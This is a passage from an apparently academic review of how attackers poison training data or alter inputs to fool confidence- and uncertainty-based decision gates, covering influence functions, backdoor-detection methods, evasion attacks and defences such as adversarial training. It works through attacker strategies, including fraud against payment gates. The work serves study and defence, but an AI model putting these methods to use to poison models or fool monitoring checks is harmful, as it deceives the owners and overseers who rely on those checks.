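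The second defence removes every feature that the intruder can influence. An attack then can't change the model's input, so the prediction set and its coverage stay the same. None of 180 attack attempts on three language models changed the input. Accuracy on clean traffic fell by 7 to 14 percentage points. Removing only the features that the intruder controls directly wasn't enough, because others, such as averages and rates, are calculated from them. When Li left these in, coverage fell by 0.5 to 1 point.

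A payment gate could similarly score only what the thief can't change, such as the card's history. The thief then couldn't change the mean, the median, the entropy or any other summary. But the amount and the delivery address are presumably among the best signs of fraud, so accuracy could fall more than it did for network traffic.

### Changes outside the budget and certified mistakes

The budgets in smoothing certificates are smaller than they may sound. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.25, a change of half the noise scale has a total size of 0.125. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, that is less than a tenth of a step per number if the change is spread evenly over the picture, or about 32 steps if it is concentrated on a single number. Moving the whole picture sideways by a few pixels is a far larger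 change by this measure, so the certificate does not cover it, even though a person would hardly notice it.

A certificate also covers only the routes of attack that its proof addresses. A smoothed median does not protect against poisoned training data, and the median of separately trained models does not protect against an altered input that fools most of them at once. Neither helps when the adversary changes the behaviour behind the data, for example by splitting a large purchase into small ones, because every input is then genuine.

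A conformal guarantee can hold while the gate fails at its main task, because the guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose 6% of a shop's payments are fraudulent. A rule whose set always contains only the label "honest" misses every fraud, yet its set contains the true label 94% of the time, which exceeds a 90% target. Calibrating separately on known frauds would prevent this, but frauds are rare, and a small calibration set is easy to corrupt. With 19 known frauds and a 10% error rate, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, so an adversary can make the threshold useless by overwriting two of the scores.

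## Experiments with poisoned training data

An adversary who corrupts training records changes the model itself, and with it every number the gate could use, whereas corrupting calibration scores changes only the gate's threshold. The attack budget is the number or share of corrupted records. The adversary may want bad cases to look safe or good cases to look doubtful. The damage from one false record depends largely on the *loss function*, the measure of error that training minimises. The loss function also determines which summary the model learns.

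### How the loss function selects a summary

Suppose a model predicts one number, *m*, for a group of similar payments, and each training record has a label *y*, the amount the shop lost. If the loss function is half the squared error, (*y* − *m*)²/2, each record pulls *m* towards its own label with a force of *y* − *m*, which is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to *m*. The pulls cancel when the errors add up to zero, so the model learns the mean of the labels.

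The usual loss for estimating the *p*-quantile *q* is the *pinball loss*, which equals *p*(*y* − *q*) for labels above *q* and (1 − *p*)(*q* − *y*) for labels below it. Each label above *q* pulls the estimate up with force *p*, and each label below pulls it down with force 1 − *p*, regardless of the label's distance from *q*. These pulls balance when a share *p* of the labels lies below *q*.

Models that report both a mean *m* and a variance *v* often learn them together, by making the labels as probable as possible under a normal curve. Apart from a constant, the loss function is then

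$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log v + \frac{(y-m)^2}{2v}.$$

The pull on the mean is (*y* − *m*)/*v*, which matches the gradient that *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2025) gives for normal models. The pull on the variance is ((*y* − *m*)² − *v*)/(2*v*²). It grows with the square of the error and, as for a plain variance, is negative when *y* is within one standard deviation of the mean.

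In the shoe example, the mean loss was $34, the variance 14,244 and the 95% quantile $500. A false record with a $10,000 loss has ten times as much effect on the mean as one with a $1,000 loss and 108 times as much on the variance, but the same effect on the quantile. A fraudster would rather add false records with no loss, but it takes about 28 of them to offset the effect of one genuine $1,000 loss on the mean, and 19 to offset its effect on the 95% quantile.

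Learning the variance also lets an attacker affect the mean indirectly. Each record's pull on the mean is divided by the predicted variance *v*, so if false records inflate *v* for one kind of payment, the honest records of that kind have less influence on the mean.

### The influence of one record on a trained model

The outputs of a real model share parameters, so a false record about shoes can change the prediction for watches. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a formula from robust statistics into machine learning to estimate such effects. For a training record *z* and any output *f* of the model, it is

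$$I(z, f) = -\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

- θ̂ stands for the trained model's parameters.
- ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) is the gradient of the loss on record *z*. Its negative is the direction in which *z* pulls the parameters.
- *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how firmly the whole dataset holds the parameters in place, and its inverse is large in directions where the data hold them only weakly.
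- ∇*f*(θ̂) converts the change in the parameters into a change in the output.

Adding one record to a dataset of *n* changes the output *f* by about *I*/*n*, and deleting one changes it by about −*I*/*n*. As *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes, *f* can be any function of the parameters, so the same formula applies to a predicted mean, a variance or the probability of a sentence.

For a linear model that predicts the mean as *x*ᵀθ, the influence of a record with features *x* and label *y* on the prediction for a new case *x*₀ is

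$$I = \big(x_0^{\top} H^{-1} x\big)\,\big(y - x^{\top}\hat\theta\big).$$

The first factor depends only on the features, and the second is the error in the label. For a linear model of the *p*-quantile, the second factor becomes *p* if the label is above the prediction and −(1 − *p*) if it is below. (The pinball loss has no curvature of its own, so *H* has to come from the average loss over a large population, which is smooth.) A quantile model therefore limits the effect of an extreme label but not that of an extreme feature.

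### One order that breaks a quantile regression

Suppose a shop predicts the 95% quantile of the loss on an order as a fixed multiple of the order's price. The training data contain 100 orders of $100 each. Ninety caused no loss and ten caused a loss of the full price, so the model learns a multiple of 1.

A fraudster now places one order for $12,000 and pays for it. The record is true, and its label, a loss of $0, is the most common one in the data. But with this record included, the total pinball loss is 1,050 if the multiple stays at 1 and 950 if it drops to 0. The model therefore predicts a 95% quantile of zero for every order, and a gate that blocks orders based on this quantile approves them all.

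Each record's influence is proportional to its price, so the $12,000 order counts as much as 120 ordinary ones. If the shop instead took the 95% quantile of loss divided by price, the fraudster would need 100 extra loss-free orders to get the same result.

Raising the quantile is easier. One false record of a $600 order with a $60,000 loss raises the multiple from 1 to 100, and there is no limit to how far a larger false loss can raise it. A competitor who wants the shop to block honest customers can therefore use a much less unusual price than the fraudster needs, although the false loss would look odd.

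A least-squares model of the mean is no safer, because it weights records by the square of the price. The $12,000 order cuts the model's multiple from 0.10 to 0.0007, and a $1,000 order would cut it to about 0.05. The quantile model can tolerate more poisoning before it fails, but the failure is abrupt.

The shop can limit the damage by capping prices before training, by predicting the loss as a share of the price, or by using a robust training method. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes how Peter Rousseeuw replaced the mean of the squared errors with their median, which raises the breakdown point of linear regression from 0 to 50%. However, the median ignores the worst-fitting half of the records. In the shop's data, that half would include all the fraud, so the model would learn a multiple of zero even without an attack. Certified defences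 that train separate models on separate data avoid this problem.

### Poison that looks ordinary

An adversary who expects the owner to look for outliers can use many moderate records instead of a few extreme ones. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested this on four public datasets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances. They attacked linear regressions on all four and small neural networks on the loan and heart disease data. The adversary knew the data and the model but not the defence, could choose both features and labels, and controlled up to 45% of the training set. They argue that such a large share is realistic for sensor data, because one flaw can compromise many identical devices.

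The attack adjusts the false records step by step to maximise

$$\alpha \times (\text{the model's error}) - (1-\alpha) \times (\text{risk of detection}).$$

The risk term is zero when the false records lie on a line one standard deviation above or below the clean model's predictions. At α = 1 the adversary ignores detection, and at α = 0.1 the adversary mostly tries to avoid it.

The first tests covered three defences. TRIM repeatedly refits the model to the records with the smallest errors, SEVER removes records with unusual gradients, and Huber regression limits the influence of large errors, as Huber's clipped mean does. Against the stealthiest attack, most defences made the model's error larger than it was with no defence. Even when the adversary did not try to avoid detection, some helped only when less than about 15% of the data was false.

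In a simulated example, TRIM began to fail at about 24% poisoning, even though it was given the exact number of false records. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think that the false records had by then pulled the fitted line so far towards themselves that genuine records had the larger errors. In tests on real data, the defences that need a fixed rejection rate discarded 40% of the records whatever the true share of poison, so at low levels of poisoning most of the discarded records must have been genuine. TRIM, SEVER and a similar defence called Proda still mostly did well at those levels, but did worse as the share of false records grew.

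The experiments did not include a quantile model, but a simple calculation suggests that a median would not have helped. Suppose honest labels are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and an adversary replaces 20% of them with labels exactly one σ above the centre.

| Summary of the labels | Change caused by the false labels |
|---|---|
| Mean | +0.20σ |
| Median | +0.32σ |
| 95% quantile | −0.11σ |
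| Variance | −4% |

The median moves further than the mean because a moderate false label shifts it as much as an extreme one. The 95% quantile falls even though the adversary raised the labels, because the false labels are still below it.

### What poisoning does to the predicted variance

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also examined the variance reported by a Bayesian linear regression, which is the sum of two parts:

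$$\sigma_*^2 = \hat\beta^{-1} + x_*^{\top}\,\Sigma\, x_*.$$

The predicted variance combines the noise in the labels with the uncertainty about the model's parameters. In a simulated example, it grew as the share of false records rose from 2% to 10% to 18%. The false records did not fit the same line as the honest ones, so the model learned a higher noise level. A decision rule that refers uncertain cases to people would then refer more of them, which protects against some wrong approvals but uses up the reviewers' time.

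This warning depends on the model learning the noise level from the data. If the owner fixes the noise level in advance, every extra record lowers the predicted variance whatever its label, because the formula for Σ contains the features of the training records but not their labels. A gate that abstains only when parameter uncertainty is high would therefore abstain less often as false records arrived. Even a learned noise level may not rise, as the 4% fall in the table shows.

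The paper's own defence, BayesClean, discards records that lie too far from the Bayesian model's prediction, measured in predicted standard deviations. It does not need an estimate of how many records are false. It did better than most other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the data was false, and about as well against small, aggressive attacks. DUTI, a defence that compares the data with a small set of trusted records, also did well except on the Boston house prices, where it had only eight trusted records. The neural networks had larger errors than the linear models, and the defences helped them less.

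### Attacks on the mean and the variance of one model

Few experiments poison a mean, a quantile and a variance in the same model. The closest, *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026), compares means and variances but not quantiles. Its adversary knows the data and the model, but can only delete or duplicate genuine records.

The first test used 200 simulated records with two correlated features. With 100 deletions and duplications, the attack moved the estimated effect of the first feature from about 2 to 0. When Naveiro and colleagues targeted the variance of this estimate instead, the attack increased it more than tenfold while the estimate barely moved. With 200 records and this correlation, a shift of 2 is also large, about 17 times the estimate's original standard deviation, so these figures do not show that the variance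 is easier to attack.

The variance attack probably works by deleting records in which the two features disagree, since these records separate the features' effects. Raising the correlation between the features from 0.8 to 0.98 would by itself multiply the variance by nine. An adversary who wants the model to look more certain can duplicate records, because each copy counts as new evidence. Duplicating every record would roughly halve the variance without changing the estimate.

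In a second test, the adversary deleted 20 of 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. The estimated effect of frequent flooding on zinc levels fell from 0.42 to 0.05. The width of its 95% interval rose only from 0.48 to 0.51, so an owner who watched only the stated uncertainty would have had little warning.

In the third test, the adversary tried to reverse a decision. A regulator orders work to reduce radon, a radioactive gas, in a home if the expected health cost exceeds the $2,000 price of the work. For a home in Lake County, Minnesota, the expected cost was about $2,188. The adversary deleted seven of the 919 homes in the survey, all outside Lake County, which lowered the expected cost to $1,976 and reversed the decision. The deletions worked because the model uses data from other counties to improve its estimate for each county.

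Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because its expected cost was already close to the threshold, so seven deletions would not reverse a typical decision. The attack lowered both the predicted radon level and the predicted variance. Both affect the expected cost, because the model predicts the logarithm of the radon level, and greater spread in the logarithm raises the average level. A decision rule based on the median radon level would have been affected only by the drop in the predicted level, but it would also have ignored the risk of very high readings.

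How a model calculates a mean can matter as much as the choice of the mean. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked five methods that use past records to estimate the average result of a new policy, such as a treatment plan. People would adopt the policy only if the estimate was high enough. The adversary computed each record's influence on the estimate and slightly changed the most influential records. Corrupting 3% to 5% of the observed states caused errors of more than 340% in a simulation of HIV treatment and 100% in a standard control problem.

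All five methods estimate the same mean, but weighted importance sampling and a closely related method were generally more robust than the other three. Both divide by the sum of the weights they give to past records, which keeps their estimates within the range of the observed rewards. One of the weaker methods divides by the number of records instead, so a few very large weights can push its estimate far outside that range. This probably explains part of the difference in robustness.

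### Searching for poisoned records in deep networks

An owner can also use influence functions to trace a strange prediction back to the training records that caused it. In deep networks, however, the formula is only approximate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two reasons: the loss is not convex, so a network can settle into many different solutions, and the Hessian may be badly conditioned, which makes its inverse unreliable.

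In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on image classifiers trained on 50,000 small photographs. They poisoned 0.25% to 1% of the images so that the network misclassified certain test images, and gave each influence method one misclassified image to start from. The table compares their method with EK-FAC, a leading way to approximate the formula, on the ten-class set of photographs with 1% poisoned.

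| Attack | EK-FAC: poisoned images found | EK-FAC: flagged images that were poisoned | Δ-Influence: poisoned images found | Δ-Influence: flagged images that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
| Small patch in a corner | 67.1% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| Faint changes with correct labels | 17.4% | 0.8% | 19.4% | 3.3% |

Random flagging would be right 1% of the time. EK-FAC had to flag about 17,000 images, a third of the training set, to find all 500 with the faint pattern. It did no better than chance on the attack with correct labels. TRAK, another approximation, was right for at most 1.9% of the images it flagged in any test.

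Δ-Influence uses the same formula but measures how the scores change when the misclassified image is altered. It blurs, rotates or recolours the image, gives it a random label, and recomputes every training image's influence. The influence of poisoned images usually drops each time, while the influence of clean images shows no consistent trend. After the model was retrained without the flagged images, the attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six combinations of attack and dataset, compared with three of the six for EK-FAC.

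The attack with correct labels shows that a defence doesn't have to find most of the poison. Removing the 19.4% of poisoned images that Δ-Influence found stopped the attack completely, but the attack still worked every time when the other 80.6% were removed instead. Δ-Influence needs at least one prediction that the owner already knows to be wrong, so it can't help with a fraud that the gate approved and nobody noticed.

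Influence functions are also limited because they score records one at a time. Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey reports that related records can have a much larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. An adversary who adds many similar records can therefore make each one look unimportant. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which covers text-summarisation models, uses influence scores only as a first filter. It ranks the training examples by their average influence on 1,000 clean documents and passes the highest-ranked to a second filter that examines their meaning.

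## Experiments with altered inputs to image classifiers

An adversary without access to the training data can still alter the model's input. Most experiments on this kind of attack use image classifiers and limit how much the adversary can change the image. The size of the change needed to alter the predicted label can differ greatly from the size needed to alter the model's confidence in that label.

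### Why confidence moves before the label

A classifier gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the top probability depends only on the margin *m* between the scores and equals 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>). A margin of 3 gives a top probability of 0.953.

Suppose a gate accepts predictions with a top probability of at least 0.9, which corresponds to a margin of 2.2. For an input with a margin of 3, an adversary has to lower the margin by about 0.8 to make the gate reject the prediction, and by 3 to change the label. If the margin falls in proportion to the input change, the rejection requires a change about 27% as large as the one needed to change the label.

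An equally small change can get a wrong label accepted. If the model has mislabelled a case with a margin of 1.5, its top probability is 0.82 and the gate defers the case. Raising the margin by 0.7 gets the case accepted with the same wrong label. The gate does make one attack harder. An adversary who starts from a correct prediction with a margin of 3 and wants a wrong label accepted has to move the margin by 5.2, first down to zero and then up to 2.2 in favour of the wrong class. Without the gate, a move of 3 would be enough.

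With two classes, the entropy and variance of a single model's prediction also depend only on the margin. A top probability of 0.9 corresponds to an entropy of 0.47 bits and a variance of 0.09, so gates with these three thresholds make the same decisions and are equally easy to attack. The choice of measure can matter only with more than two classes or more than one model.

### Attacks that leave every label intact

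In 2021, Galil and El-Yaniv were the first to show that small input changes can make a classifier's confidence scores unreliable without changing its predicted labels. Their attack lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises the confidence of wrong ones. If a change would alter the predicted label, the attack shrinks the change until the label stays the same.

They measured the damage with a *risk-coverage curve*, which plots the error rate among accepted predictions as a tester accepts a growing share of them, starting with the most confident. The area under the curve is the average of these error rates. Suppose a model makes four predictions and one is wrong, so its accuracy is 75%. If the wrong prediction is the least confident, the error rates for accepting one, two, three and four predictions are 0%, 0%, 0% and 25%, which average about 6%. If the wrong prediction is the most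 confident, the rates are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, which average about 52%.

The attack left the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, unchanged at 76.01% on the 50,000 ImageNet test photographs. But the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000, rose from 69.9 to 456.6. This means the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all acceptance rates, rose from 7% to 46%. At this accuracy, a perfect confidence ranking would score 31, a random one about 240 and the worst possible one 582. Accepting predictions at random would therefore have led to fewer errors on average than relying on the attacked model's confidence.

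The adversary in this test could not see inside the target model. They designed the changes on ten other ResNet50 networks and queried the target only for its labels. The average change was about 2% of the brightness range for each colour value, but a change of about 0.3% was enough to raise the score to 437. When the adversary had full access to the model, a change of about 0.2% raised the score to 555, close to the worst possible ranking.

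Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked two methods that combine several predictions. An *ensemble* averages the predictions of networks trained from different random starting points. *Dropout*, as used here, runs one network many times with random parts switched off and computes uncertainty from the combined results. The table shows the area under the curve, times 1,000, for an adversary with full access.

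| Source of the confidence score | No attack | Changes up to 0.05% of the brightness range | Changes up to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50, top probability | 70 | 269 | 555 |
| Five ResNet50s, averaged | 64 | 155 | 523 |
| Ten ResNet50s, averaged | 63 | 134 | 511 |
| One MobileNetV2, top probability | 90 | 377 | 625 |
| MobileNetV2 with dropout, entropy over 30 runs | 95 | 343 | 623 |

Ensembles resisted the attacks better than single networks, and larger ensembles did better than smaller ones, but most of the advantage disappeared with the larger budget. The smaller budget is somewhat artificial because it is about an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so an adversary could use it only by feeding numbers directly to the model. Against an adversary without access to the model, the ensemble of five kept more of its advantage, scoring 381 compared with the single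 network's 457. It scored 291 when the adversary had designed the changes on networks of other types.

The fourth method, SelectiveNet, trains a separate output, or head, to decide which cases to reject. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, one version accepted 78% of cases, with an error rate of 0.67% among them. After the attack, the error rate at the same acceptance rate was 8.29%, which means the head accepted nearly all of the model's mistakes. The model was wrong on 6.46% of all the photographs, and accepting every mistake would have produced an error rate of 8.30%.

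The most damaging attack on SelectiveNet targeted the top probability instead of the rejection head. The top probability was also the most damaging target for a gate that uses the variance between dropout runs. On MobileNetV2, targeting it raised that gate's score from 120 to 624, while targeting the variance itself raised the score only to 453. An owner who switches from top probability to variance gains little, because the same attack changes both.

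These scores apply to an adversary who alters every picture and knows, or can estimate well, which predictions are right. A fraudster usually controls only their own cases and wants only to raise confidence. The area under the curve also combines wrong approvals with needless deferrals, so it can't show which of these errors a gate with a fixed threshold would make.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence

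In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), published a year before Galil and El-Yaniv's work, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues ran separate attacks to raise and to lower a model's uncertainty, but did not require the labels to stay the same. They studied *Dirichlet-based* models, which produce a positive number for each class. Dividing each number by their total gives the class probabilities, and the total indicates how much evidence the model has. Outputs of 9 and 1 give the same probabilities as outputs of 900 and 100, but the second pair represents a hundred times as much evidence. A low total should mean that the input is unlike the training data.

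Kopetzki and colleagues tested whether four such models, trained on CIFAR-10, could detect that photographs of house numbers were unfamiliar. On a measure where 100 is perfect detection, the best model scored 82.8 without an attack. This fell to 28.9 when a moderate attack made its predictions on familiar photographs look uncertain, and to 20.8 when an attack of the same size made its predictions on house numbers look certain. Another model was more vulnerable to the first kind of attack, so neither kind was always more effective. One of the four was trained with examples of unfamiliar pictures, but it was the weakest even without an attack.

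The experiments also included tables of numbers, which are closer to payment records than images are. One model, PostNet, estimates how common similar inputs were in its training data. On readings from an electric drive, a moderate attack that made unfamiliar records look familiar cut PostNet's score from 74.5 to 32.1. With an attack eight times as large, the score was 99.4, probably because the altered records were now far from any training data. This doesn't protect the owner much, because the adversary can choose the smaller change.

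In 2023, Ledda and colleagues removed the attacker's need to know the right answers, though they tested only overconfidence attacks. Their most effective attack pushed the model further towards the class it already predicted, which lowered both the entropy and the variance between runs without reducing accuracy. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar photographs, large enough attacks made the tested methods reject the familiar ones first.

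Unlike Galil and El-Yaniv, Ledda and colleagues found that ensembles were the least robust method and dropout the most. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with single networks, while Ledda and colleagues compared an ensemble of five with dropout. Some of Ledda and colleagues' evidence also concerns the raw size of the variance, which fell to about one millionth for the ensemble and one ten-thousandth for dropout. Both values could be far below a gate's threshold. Their accuracy curves on the mixed photographs are better evidence for dropout because they depend only on the ranking.

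A test on image segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, shows a limit of such attacks. The model was uncertain at the edges of objects, and reducing the variance directly did not remove this uncertainty. Pushing every pixel towards the most common class, usually the background, removed it, but by driving the model towards labelling the whole picture as background. A doctor looking for a tumour's outline might notice that it was missing, even if the reported uncertainty was low.

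### Are Bayesian networks naturally robust?

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many networks drawn from its distribution over parameters. An attack that fools one of these networks might not fool the others, and their disagreement might reveal the attack. In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (2017), Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae reported that the predictions of four kinds of Bayesian network became more uncertain when an attack altered pictures of handwritten digits. They concluded that uncertainty could help detect attacks. But they used a single-step attack designed only to change the label, not to keep the uncertainty low.

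Ledda and colleagues describe a 2017 detector that used the variance between dropout runs to catch 96% of altered pictures, while wrongly flagging 1% of unaltered ones. An attack designed to avoid the detector succeeded 98% of the time, though it needed unusually large changes to the pictures.

Theory provided a stronger argument for Bayesian networks. Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small input change increases the model's error fastest. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) considered infinitely wide networks with unlimited data, and assumed that real pictures fill only a thin slice of all possible pictures. Two networks can then agree on every real picture while their errors increase in opposite directions outside the slice. The gradient averages to zero over all such networks, so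 the attack has no direction to follow. The paper also reported experiments in which finite Bayesian networks resisted attack.

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) accepted the theory but found errors in the experiments. The original code averaged the gradients of the separate networks instead of taking the gradient of their averaged prediction. It also applied the softmax function twice, and numerical overflow set many of the gradients to zero. These errors made the attacks too weak. Correcting them lowered the reported accuracy under attack from 97.0% to 2.19% for networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most exact method available, and from 93.8% to 0.07% for a faster approximate method.

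Feng and colleagues then tested whether uncertainty could be used to detect the attacks. They mixed equal numbers of clean and altered digits, rejected the most uncertain first, and averaged the accuracy over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that rejects all the clean pictures first 12.5%. Under an attack on both the label and the uncertainty, the three approximate methods scored between 18% and 27%, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored a poor but better than random 60%. When the attack instead made pictures of clothing look like familiar digits, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's score fell to 47%, and the other methods scored between 15% and 20%.

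More exact Bayesian calculation therefore seems to help, but it is practical only for small networks. Feng and colleagues found no advantage in using epistemic uncertainty instead of total uncertainty. In most of their tests, altered pictures had lower uncertainty than clean ones, even when the attack targeted only the label, so detectors cannot rely on attacks raising uncertainty.

### Attacks on a point prediction and on the whole distribution

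Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, study the attacks in a more general form. Their adversary starts from an input *x* and looks for an altered input *x*′ within a distance ε. The first attack targets one number:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[g(x',Y)\mid x',\mathcal{D}\big]-G^*\Big)^2.$$

The adversary chooses the function *g* and the target value *G*\*. If *g* is the outcome itself, the attack moves the mean. If *g* is 1 when the outcome exceeds some limit and 0 otherwise, it moves the probability of exceeding that limit. The second attack targets the whole predictive distribution. The adversary chooses a false distribution π<sub>*A*</sub> and makes the model's prediction as similar to it as possible:

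$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid x',\mathcal{D})\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Both attacks require only sampling from the model's predictions and computing gradients, so they work on models too complicated for exact formulas.

Linear regression shows why one attack can be much harder than the other. In a Bayesian regression, the predicted mean changes in proportion to the input. The predicted variance, as in the poisoning experiments, is the noise variance plus a term for uncertainty about the parameters. Only the second term depends on the input, and it shrinks with more training data. In Arce and colleagues' first example, two features have effects of −1 and 2, the noise variance is 1, and the model learns from 700 records. An input change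 of 0.45 is enough to raise the mean by 1, but doubling the variance would require an input about 26 standard deviations from the centre of the data. With only ten training records, about 3 standard deviations would be enough, because the model is much less certain of the effects.

This is the reverse of the margin example, because an attacker can easily change the best guess but not the variance, which measures uncertainty. The variance is hard to attack because it hardly depends on the input, so the owner can't use it to identify risky inputs. A gate that defers high-variance cases would treat almost all cases alike.

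Experiments on real data fit this explanation. Arce and colleagues attacked linear regressions that predicted wine quality, building heating needs and California house prices. For house prices, an input change of 0.2 reduced the typical distance between the predicted mean and the adversary's target from 2.27 to 0.36, and a change of 0.5 reduced it to 0.025. For heating needs, a change of 0.5 reduced the distance only from 5.96 to 3.52, so some models are much easier to steer than others.

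They then tried to give the house-price predictions twice their original mean and four times their original variance. An input change of 0.2 reduced the divergence from this target from 4.00 to 0.82, but a change of 0.5 did not reduce it further. For normal distributions, reaching the target mean without changing the variance would leave a divergence of ½ ln ¼ + 2 − ½, or about 0.81. The attack therefore seems to have reached the target mean but barely changed the variance.

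Highly correlated features weaken this protection. When the two features in the simulated example had a correlation of 0.98, the attack raised the variance even with plenty of data, though it also unintentionally shifted the mean. More flexible models also let the adversary change the predictions more. In one test, a winery reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency that uses a small Bayesian neural network. A change of 0.7 raised both the mean and the variance of the predicted quality, and the probability of a score above 7.5 rose from almost zero to more than 0.9.

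When the winery tried to raise the wine's expected value to a target of 3, attacks designed on a network with a different structure worked nearly as well as attacks designed with full knowledge of the agency's model. With only the seven most informative of the eleven measurements, the attack missed the target by 0.43, compared with 1.36 for the seven least informative. An agency that checks the most informative measurements itself would therefore make the attack much harder.

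Arce and colleagues trained a Bayesian network on handwritten digits and also showed it pictures of letters. Without an attack, its predictions had low entropy for digits and high entropy for letters, so a gate could tell them apart. The adversary tried to raise the entropy for digits and lower it for letters. Raising it was easier, whether the attack targeted a point prediction or the whole distribution, and a change of 0.5 made the network almost useless for recognising unfamiliar pictures. When the adversary lowered the entropy for letters instead, a change of the same size still nearly removed the difference between the two groups.

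The starting points may explain much of this. Suppose a digit has a top probability of 0.99 and the other nine classes share the rest equally. The top class's score leads the others by 6.8, and reducing that lead by 2.4 takes the probability below a threshold of 0.9. A letter with a top probability of 0.3 has a lead of 1.35 and needs another 3.0 to reach the same threshold. The two attacks also used different pictures, so the test doesn't show that raising entropy is easier for any given picture. *The Confidence Trap* found the opposite for graph neural networks, where the attacks had to preserve the label.

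If raising uncertainty is usually easier than lowering it, the easiest attack on such a gate is to overload its reviewers. That would only slightly reassure an owner who mainly fears wrong approvals, because attacks that lowered uncertainty also succeeded with small changes to the input.

### Adversarial training as a defence

*Adversarial training* is the standard defence against attacks on the predicted label. During training, the owner alters each example in the way that most increases the model's error, and the model learns to classify the altered version correctly. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) argues that this also protects uncertainty estimates.

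Their theory covers two classes. Suppose the true probability of the first class is *z*, and an adversary can shift the model's predicted probability by up to β. At the balance point of adversarial training, the model predicts

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1).$$

If *z* is 0.95 and β is 0.1, the model predicts 0.86. An adversarially trained model is therefore less confident than it should be on clean inputs. Ledda and colleagues conclude that an overconfidence attack has to lower the entropy by more, because the entropy starts higher. They also conclude that an underconfidence attack can't reach the maximum entropy without bringing the model to the point where its label flips, and that adversarial training makes that point harder to reach.

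Neither conclusion means that a gate is fully protected. The owner would have to lower the threshold to accept as many clean cases as before, which removes some or all of the extra distance an overconfidence attack must cover. As the margin example shows, an underconfidence attack can also succeed with a much smaller change to the input than it would take to change the label.

The experiments give the defence more support. Ledda and colleagues attacked 23 adversarially trained image classifiers and measured the *uncertainty span*, the gap between the highest and lowest entropy that an attack could produce for an image. On CIFAR-10, where entropy can range from 0 to 2.3, the average span was between 0.34 and 0.92 for 14 of the 15 models. The fifteenth had a span of only 0.15, but they call this unreliable because the model's design hides the gradients that the attack needs. On ImageNet, where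 entropy can reach 6.9, the spans ranged from 1.3 to 2.3.

They also disguised pictures from new classes as familiar ones. Before the attack, the chance that a new picture had higher entropy than a familiar one was between 82% and 84% for all six models tested. The attack reduced it to between 64% and 68% for five of them, which is still better than guessing. For the sixth it fell from 84% to 35%, so that model's entropy had become misleading. Yet that model kept 64% of its labels correct under ordinary attacks, more than several models with much narrower uncertainty spans, which shows that a model's labels can be robust when its confidence is not.

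The tables contain no ordinarily trained model for comparison. Ledda and colleagues rely on their 2023 result that small changes could completely break undefended models. Galil and El-Yaniv made a direct comparison in 2021, using two versions of EfficientNet, another image classifier. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, times 1,000, for an adversary with full access.

| Largest change, as a share of the brightness range | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
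|---|---|---|
| No attack | 69 | 73 |
| 0.005% | 81 | 79 |
| 0.05% | 292 | 145 |
| 0.5% | 553 | 570 |

Adversarial training halved the score at the middle budget but had no effect at the largest. This result may understate the defence's potential, because the method used here was mainly meant to improve recognition of ordinary pictures. Ledda and colleagues tested networks trained specifically to resist attacks, and allowed changes of about 3% on CIFAR-10.

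In 2020, Kopetzki and colleagues used randomised smoothing to measure what share of pictures a Dirichlet-based model would provably keep sorting correctly as familiar or unfamiliar. For one model with ordinary training, the share was 83% of familiar pictures and 4% of unfamiliar ones. After training on attacks on its uncertainty estimates, the figures were 1% and 99%. The training had mostly replaced one error with the other, probably in part because the sorting threshold had moved. Training with random noise gave a better balance for another model, at 63% and 93%.

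Standard adversarial training concentrates on input changes large enough to flip a label, so Galil and El-Yaniv suggest training on much smaller changes or on attacks that target the model's confidence.

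## Experiments with language models: token probabilities, stated confidence and judge scores

An image classifier produces one probability distribution for each picture. A language model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and produces a new distribution for each token. A gate's designer can turn this output into a confidence score in several ways:

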